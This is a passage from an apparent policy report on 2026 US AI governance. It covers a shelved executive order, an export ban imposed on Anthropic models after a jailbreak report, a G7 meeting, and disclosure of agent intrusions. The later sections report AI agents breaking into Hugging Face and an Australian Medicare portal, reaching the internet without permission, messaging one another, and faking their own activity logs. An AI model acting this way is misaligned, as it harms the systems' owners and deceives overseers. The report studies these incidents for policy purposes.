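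The reports differ on the part played by Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Politico mentions opposition from other industry leaders but does not name them. Semafor reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

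The Post reported that calls with Sacks and industry leaders helped persuade Trump not to sign, and that Musk and Zuckerberg were among those who warned him about the order. But one of its sources put their calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone. Trump then told his staff that the order could not move forward. On that timeline, Musk and Zuckerberg might have helped prolong the postponement, but they could not have caused it.

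Musk called the Post's account false. He wrote that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Both men had reasons to deny any influence. The Post's own timeline supports their account of when they spoke to him, but Axios' contradicts it, so their influence on the decision not to sign is unproven.

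The evidence for Sacks's influence is better, but it also comes from unnamed people. The official who accused him of derailing the order may have had reason to blame him for an embarrassing failure. Several news organisations may have relied on the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

Explaining his decision on the record, Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to interfere with that lead. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). His reason closely matches the argument that unnamed officials attribute to Sacks, but Trump may have needed little persuading, since one Axios source said he "just hates regulation".

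Four people told Politico that the delay was also partly because several chief executives could not attend at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send less senior executives. These scheduling problems would not explain Trump's objections to the text.

### Sacks's case against the order

Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them down and help China win the race. The review would have delayed a model's release but not the training of the next one, and it would also have slowed the Chinese developers who learn from released American models. A 90-day wait would therefore not necessarily have cut the American lead, which 80,000 Hours estimates at six and a half months, by almost half.

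Competition among American companies was a better reason for concern. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that developers who took part would release their models later than those who did not. They add that CAISI might not have the staff to review every model, since developers had recently released six in three months. They still supported the order because they thought the threat of AI-assisted hacking outweighed these drawbacks.

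Sacks also warned that the scheme could delay small updates. Officials replied that it would not, but the draft did not mention updates. Whether they were delayed would have depended on how the NSA defined a covered model.

More broadly, he feared that companies would come to need the government's permission in practice, even though the order had a clause ruling out licences. Without any licensing law, the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. It had not examined OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 as closely, even though tests by OpenAI and UK AISI found that model almost as capable. Companies that had seen this might well have hesitated to refuse a "voluntary" review.

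Cancelling the order did not remove that informal power. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called the alternative to a formal process "opaque and essentially lawless". With written terms, companies would at least have known what the government could ask for and had something to cite if it asked for more.

Sacks also reportedly warned that a future administration could abuse the system. Officials replied that the order would not bind Trump's successors. That is true but not very reassuring, because a successor could inherit a working test and a procedure for reviewing models, and make participation compulsory.

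### Did private access keep the race unrestrained?

The calls to Trump fit the view that a few opponents used private access to stop a safety measure. Sacks had told the drafters he could accept the order, then took his objections to the president without telling them. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part in weeks of confidential discussions, but no published account describes Trump consulting either company before he decided.

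People who wanted stronger rules had even less access. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had to use an open letter to argue for government testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group with an interest in the result, 79% of Republican voters supported testing before release.

The order would not have restrained the race much. Developers could have stayed out of the scheme, and those that joined could have released their models whatever the tests found. The main benefit would have been to give the government and its partners more time to fix software before attackers could use a new model.

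Supporters of the order had also used private access. Amodei had met Wiles and Bessent, and companies had helped shape the text under non-disclosure agreements. The public could read the draft only because someone leaked it.

The delay may have mattered more for diplomacy. According to a source quoted in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Bessent could not start exploring a similar framework with China until the administration had settled its policy at home. The argument about keeping America's lead over China had therefore delayed both the order and possible talks with China about the risks.

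### Did the calls correct a flawed order?

The draft had faults. Ninety days was a long time in an industry that released new models every few weeks. A classified test would have been hard for outsiders to challenge, and officials who helped choose the trusted partners could have favoured some companies over others. A tech industry source told Axios it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had for its leading role. Trump was entitled to reject a text he disliked, and some of Sacks's objections reflected concerns companies had already raised.

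Fortune (2026) reports that Trump signed a replacement on 2 June with a review period of up to 30 days, and WIRED found few other substantive changes. If the calls corrected the order, they mostly corrected the length of the review. The new version was still open to the objections that voluntary review might become compulsory and that a later government might abuse it. Sacks had already asked for a shorter period when officials briefed him, so they could have made that change without cancelling the ceremony.

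Sacks probably helped to delay a mild measure by 12 days and shorten its review period by two-thirds. He could do this because he had access to the president at the last moment, when the people who had written the order could not answer him. Bohr also had no chance to answer when Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his proposal at Hyde Park in September 1944. Wiles and Bessent, however, could reply to Sacks directly before Trump approved the shorter period, because they attended a White House meeting that Sacks joined by phone.

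## The access ban and the closed G7 lunch, June 2026

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that President Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The following week Dario Amodei had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, most of which had just lost access to the models.

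### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for defence. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and India, had access to Mythos 5. They used it to look for weaknesses in energy, water, health and telecoms systems.

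According to two people close to Anthropic, the American government knew that the release was coming. One said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had notified officials several times and heard no objection. The other told Reuters that the government had approved the release, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports.

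Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Axios does not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any compete with Anthropic.

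An administration official told Axios that colleagues spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m.

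Allied governments seem to have had no warning. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but none of the main accounts of that Friday mentions a call to the UK or any other allied government.

### A licence to use a model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the ban through an *is-informed letter*, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis in Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

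The letter also covered *deemed exports*, in which a foreign national receives controlled technology inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access to a model their company had built. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It was also legally doubtful. Foreign users of Fable 5 send questions and receive answers, but the model stays on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that such remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under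 the controls, which suggests that existing law may not have covered it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### The reason given, and the evidence for it

Two news agencies saw the letter and described it differently. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters says he warned of an unacceptable risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would obtain the models. The most likely explanation is that he repeated the legal test for the control without offering evidence that the models met it. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

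*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a press report that offered another explanation, suggesting that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might copy it. The press report relied on one source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

Anthropic later tested the jailbreak on eight other models. All of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If so, the technique in Amazon's report gave Chinese intelligence nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had a great deal at stake in these tests, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown the report by Anthropic, thought the response was "way out of line" with the findings, and more than 80 security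 executives and experts asked the government to lift the ban.

A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem when it could have fixed it or paused access. Officials also had some reason for caution on the Friday, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards could hack better than nearly any human expert and nobody could yet be sure how much of that ability the jailbreak would expose. But that was an argument for a short pause while CAISI checked, and it doesn't explain why the order barred Germans from the model but not Americans.

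### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the ban. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic described these partners as American organisations. The company also regained the right to give its foreign staff access. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 was available again around the world.

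Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. The classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for its research. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the government probably gained more in access than users gained in safety. Lutnick's public explanation was that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

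Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing with the American government when its international partners could use it again.

The ban also affected other developers. DW reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". David Sacks had warned in May that companies would come to need the government's permission in practice. In June they did, although the government's leverage came from export law, not the testing scheme he had opposed.

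### The meeting in Évian

The G7 leaders met in the French town of Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June, while the ban was in force. At the opening dinner, national representatives talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to three diplomatic sources in NewsX's *Why Anthropic's Mythos Became The Hottest Topic At G7*. The partners might be countries or companies. The summit ended without an agreement on such access.

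The summit's last day included a working lunch on AI that was closed to the press. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Trump brought Lutnick, Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Amodei attended with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta. The heads of smaller developers also came, including Arthur Mensch of France's Mistral and Aidan Gomez of Canada's Cohere, as did executives from Germany, Italy, Britain, Japan and India. The G7 Information Centre's *Participants* (2026) lists eight partner and invited countries at the summit, including India and the United Arab Emirates but not China.

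### What participants said publicly

OpenAI was the only company to brief reporters, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). OpenAI released Altman's main proposal, an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and help nations cooperate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the forum would be for democratic countries, with the United States leading it. He said agreed standards would help those countries keep their access to frontier models.

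President Macron of France called the leaders' discussions productive but said they had reached no conclusion on how to handle frontier models. He warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. Clubic reports that he gave this warning to his fellow leaders, while InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026) presents it alongside his account of the talks. Macron expected democratic countries to set up a platform for cooperation on AI in the following months.

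Prime Minister Modi of India posted that access to AI "must also be broad and inclusive", as IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026) reports. His published remarks did not mention the ban. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had been blunter on his way to the summit, telling reporters in Ireland that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said the United States was leading China.

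### What others reported from the room

The rest comes from people who spoke anonymously and from remarks that Axios says it confirmed in *New global order* (2026). Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". He and Hassabis asked for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, according to two CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, cyber and biological threats, and chip trade that excluded China. Hassabis described a standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

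Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. This is consistent with what he had said in Ireland, since Canada could follow American testing standards while building up other suppliers. Modi was more worried in private than in public. People who knew about the discussion said he objected to the ban and argued that democracies needed advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure.

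Altman's forum closely resembled the coalition once Lehane had explained that America would lead the forum and democracies would join it, though press reports contrasted the two. Amodei went further by asking for a trade bloc. A group of democracies might agree on how to test a model, but it would not give Washington and Beijing a way to verify each other's restraint, and Beijing could easily take the trade bloc as a sign that the race was under way. No published account of the lunch mentions anyone asking for slower development, which Amodei called for in September.

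Amodei also had a commercial reason to plead for unity, because government orders barred foreign customers from using his newest products. He was asking allied leaders to trust American leadership five days after the United States had cut off their access. The leaders made no binding commitment. The G7 adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but did not set up a coalition or a testing forum.

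### Why a private decision can push allies to build

A country that relies on American models saves the cost of developing its own but may lose access to them without notice. Suppose building an alternative would cost it 10 and a sudden cut-off would cost it 50. Building one then makes sense if the chance of a cut-off is above one in five. Before June, an allied minister could reasonably have put that chance close to zero.

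Secrecy makes the chance of a ban harder to estimate. The minister could read a published rule to learn what triggers a ban and how to avoid one. The letter to Anthropic was private and contained no detailed evidence, so allies learned only that they could lose a model in an evening for reasons nobody would explain. They would have learned much the same thing if the decision had been right.

If several allies responded by building frontier AI models, the race would have more competitors, which usually raises the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A national AI model that stayed a year or two behind would be less dangerous because it wouldn't threaten those leading the race, and it would still protect the country if its access were cut off.

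### Did the ban have that effect?

Allied companies and politicians, including Carney and Macron, talked as if it had. Many officials in Britain and Europe took the ban as a reminder of their dependence, according to The Indian Express's *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Indian founders and investors argued online about whether to build more at home. Mensch and Gomez both warned the summit about relying on American suppliers, though each sells an alternative.

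Spending would be better evidence of the ban's effect than speeches, but the best-known plans predate the ban. In early June, the European Commission and Canada each announced measures to boost home-grown AI. Canada wanted to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest companies. The ban can't have prompted these plans, though it may have made them easier to defend.

Much of what allies asked for in Évian was access to American models. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *앤트로픽 CEO “AI로 분열 안 돼”…G7서 AI 수출통제 쟁점* reports that the United States and the EU began talks on priority access. Macron argued that nobody would pay for American models that might become unavailable at any moment. Some of the talk about independence was probably bargaining, since a customer who wants better terms has good reason to mention other suppliers.

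On 25 and 26 June, before Lutnick had lifted the ban, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. They would probably not have joined if they had given up on working with Washington. But joining also made sense for an ally that wanted to depend less on American AI, because it would need a secure supply of chips to build its own frontier models.

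## How governments learned that AI agents had broken into real systems

On 18 June 2026, while the American ban on Anthropic's newest models was still in force, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by deciding each step itself. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later. Agents from at least four American companies have got into outsiders' computer systems, and most of what governments know about these intrusions comes from the companies themselves.

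### Who knew, and when

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers. The agent in Australia, which was researching public spending on medicine, bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents also hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local also says Meta's AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but gives no dates, so the table below omits Meta.

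Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators that the company's models had entered three organisations' systems from test environments that were online by mistake, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief Ukrainian news item. Google confirmed the intrusions in September.

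A dash in the table marks a date missing from these accounts.

| Incident | Event | Developer aware | Victim told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though it had already found the attack | By 16 July, when the victim had gone to law enforcement | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
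| OpenAI, German website | May | – | – | – | September, by Reuters |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Late July | Soon after, by Anthropic's account | – | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | – | – | – | September |

The latest intrusion in the table was the first to become public, because Hugging Face caught it. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their old records and found the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's three cases. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet, both companies might have searched much later, or not at all.

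### Hugging Face

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by the time it published its account on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At that point, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. In its August incident report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

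Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and announced this the next day.

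That was quick counting from 20 July, but OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

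OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In its account of the initial response, OpenAI mentions the affected companies, lawyers and outside security experts, but no government body.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, covers what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, a period that ends a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not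 to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and responded.

OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for when it learned of these events. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' work but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests that narrower early inquiries could make the basic facts public sooner.

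### The Medicare portal

On 23 November, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show how slowly news of the intrusion reached Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

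During those 29 days, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in person. The intrusion did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Culmea ironiei*. Neither account establishes that Altman knew about it. If he did not, he could not have told Marles, even though he was the company's most senior private channel to the Australian government.

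At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, received an email at an address where the public can report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used, said there was no sign that the model had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not open the message until almost 36 hours later.

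They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the country's electronic intelligence agency that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The flaw had stayed open for about three months after the agent used it. Anyone else who found it in that time could have used it, so the delay was a security problem as well as a discourtesy, though Marles later called the impact "relatively minor".

The Australian government was slow as well. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. A member of the responsible minister's staff had suggested advising the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

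Like OpenAI, Australian officials wanted to control the publicity. On 18 September the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents overseas and worried that Australia's might be next. The head of security at Services Australia replied that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach six days later from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

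### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI first attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, but had learned that it was better to tell them something early. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear.

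Waiting for facts is sometimes sensible, because a company that has searched billions of records will turn up false alarms, and a mistaken warning could make a hospital or a ministry shut down a service unnecessarily. But a first notice needs to give only the system, the date and a contact. OpenAI had given Hugging Face this kind of early notice in July, asking it to change its credentials when OpenAI had not yet worked out what its own agents had done.

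Hugging Face, though, had already gone public and called in law enforcement, so the truth was likely to come out, whereas nobody in Australia was looking. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A sceptic could conclude that OpenAI moves fast when it is about to be found out. But its staff may have seen stolen credentials as urgent and a two-month-old intrusion as something that only needed to be put on record. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about the Australian breach, so the email counts a little in its favour.

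Legislators also asked why the company had not called a minister. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which he called "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Contacting technical staff was reasonable, since they were the people who could close the portal. The mistake was emailing only a public inbox. Copying in the intelligence agency might have saved most of the five days between the email and the shutdown.

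Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies victims even when it does not fully understand what happened. The week before the hearing, OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. By then it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was reviewing tests back to November 2025. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusion into Australian government sites.

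Kwon told the inquiry he did not think OpenAI had used AI to write its email to Services Australia, but promised to check. Guardian Australia then reported that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it, though people reviewed the final version. Meanwhile, the government set up a taskforce to consider whether the intrusion broke Australian law. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

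### What the law requires

No AI law required any of this reporting to Australia. The EU's rules and two American laws do require frontier developers to report serious failures. Each sets different deadlines, and the EU's rules cover more kinds of incident than the American laws.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does it reach a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
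| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No duty to tell one |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No duty to tell one |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, property or infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possible under a confidentiality agreement |

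California's law was in force throughout the summer, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it arguably did not apply. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, meaning at least bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get round its own developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and the episode must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside such a test, because OpenAI had set a hacking exercise and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were unsure whether the deception condition was met, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They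 considered the greater risk of catastrophe the hardest condition to satisfy.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", which settled the matter for practical purposes. Sixteen days later, METR published its findings, which included agents faking parts of their own activity logs. Those findings make the first condition easier to meet than it looked when Snow spoke, although the third is still a matter of judgement.

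New York's RAISE Act would not have filled the gap. It uses the same definition, and it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face looks much more reportable under that list than under California's. But the EU's duties apply to models placed on the European market, and the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Governments' confidential pre-release testing might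 have missed the model for the same reason.

### Would a deadline have helped?

If all three deadlines had covered the Medicare intrusion and run from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the EU's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI's email came 26, 24 and 14 days after those dates. All three deadlines would also have passed before Altman met Marles.

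A reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time before discovery, however. Under the 72-hour rule, a report would still have come 58 days after the intrusion. Anthropic disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to look, but the tests involved went back to April. A law that starts the clock at discovery also gives a careless company more time to report than a careful one, because the careless company discovers the intrusion later.

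Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. Both the Hugging Face and the Medicare intrusions fit that description. But victims would not learn of such conduct through this requirement unless the law also lowered the threshold for reporting it.

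A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. There are reasons to keep the threshold for reporting fairly high. An office that received thousands of trivial reports could easily miss the important one, and writing reports takes engineers' time away from containing an attack.

Arnold and Llerena answer that a company could send a brief notice at once and a full report after the emergency. They would allow longer deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, and keep the shortest deadlines for the few that need an immediate response from police or security agencies. Their main complaint is that California makes reporting depend on facts that often emerge only from an investigation, such as whether a model was deceptive. They think companies should report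 without waiting for one.

They also see a problem with relying on voluntary disclosure, because companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny. OpenAI's disclosures in July led California's attorney general to investigate and Congress to demand records. The company also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. A competitor that had never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose and no reason to stop using its models. Companies in a capability race therefore have an incentive not to look too closely, which a duty that applied to every developer would weaken.

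### When the victim is a foreign government

Even an on-time report to California might not have reached the Australian government. The law lets the state share incident reports with its legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. It does not mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from California's public records law. Australia would have had to rely on OpenAI to write to it separately, or on US federal officials to pass on the information.

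The EU has a better mechanism in Article 78 of the AI Act, which allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use it, because the AI Office may soon receive reports that matter to American security. Australia would also need such an agreement, and even then European officials could choose not to share.

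A national law is more direct. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome it. Such a law could require a company to notify the Australian government whenever its agents broke into an Australian system, wherever the company had run the test. It would also give the company an official contact for these reports. The law would be harder to enforce against a developer with few staff or customers in Australia.

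Australia could treat the Medicare breach as an accident because it is an American ally and OpenAI eventually explained itself. A rival government that found an American agent in its health system, and had heard from no one about it, might reasonably suspect an American intelligence operation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has warned of this kind of mistake, and the US–China incident channel is one attempt to prevent it. But US officials cannot use the channel to explain an intrusion that the developer has not yet noticed or is still investigating.

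## Government testing behind closed doors

Governments mostly learned about the summer's intrusions from the companies whose agents had caused them. Pre-release testing is meant to let officials find things out for themselves, early enough to act. It is also a standing arrangement, unlike a phone call or a summit lunch. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models the public had never seen.

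### What developers hand over

Five American developers let CAISI test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. Meta is not among the five, although it attends White House meetings on AI.

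CAISI said when it announced the May agreements that developers often remove or weaken a model's safeguards before they hand it over. A model with its safeguards on refuses many requests for help with an attack, so testing that version would largely measure how well it refuses. Testing the model without them shows what it could do for someone who stole it or found a jailbreak. The tests focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings and after a model's release.

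CAISI's findings are supposed to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to fix. The findings are also supposed to show the government where the United States stands in international AI competition. Officials can therefore learn from a single test that a model is dangerous and how far ahead it is, and they could use the result to argue for caution or for speed.

Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The institute had already tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

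Neither body can stop a release. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, though some members of Congress have drafted bills to give it one. Its parent, the Commerce Department, did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it used export controls. A developer that gives CAISI a model might still wonder whether a bad result could reach the officials who write such orders.

### UK AISI's tests in July

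In July 2026, UK AISI used this kind of access to run cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the main classifiers that block hacking requests. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

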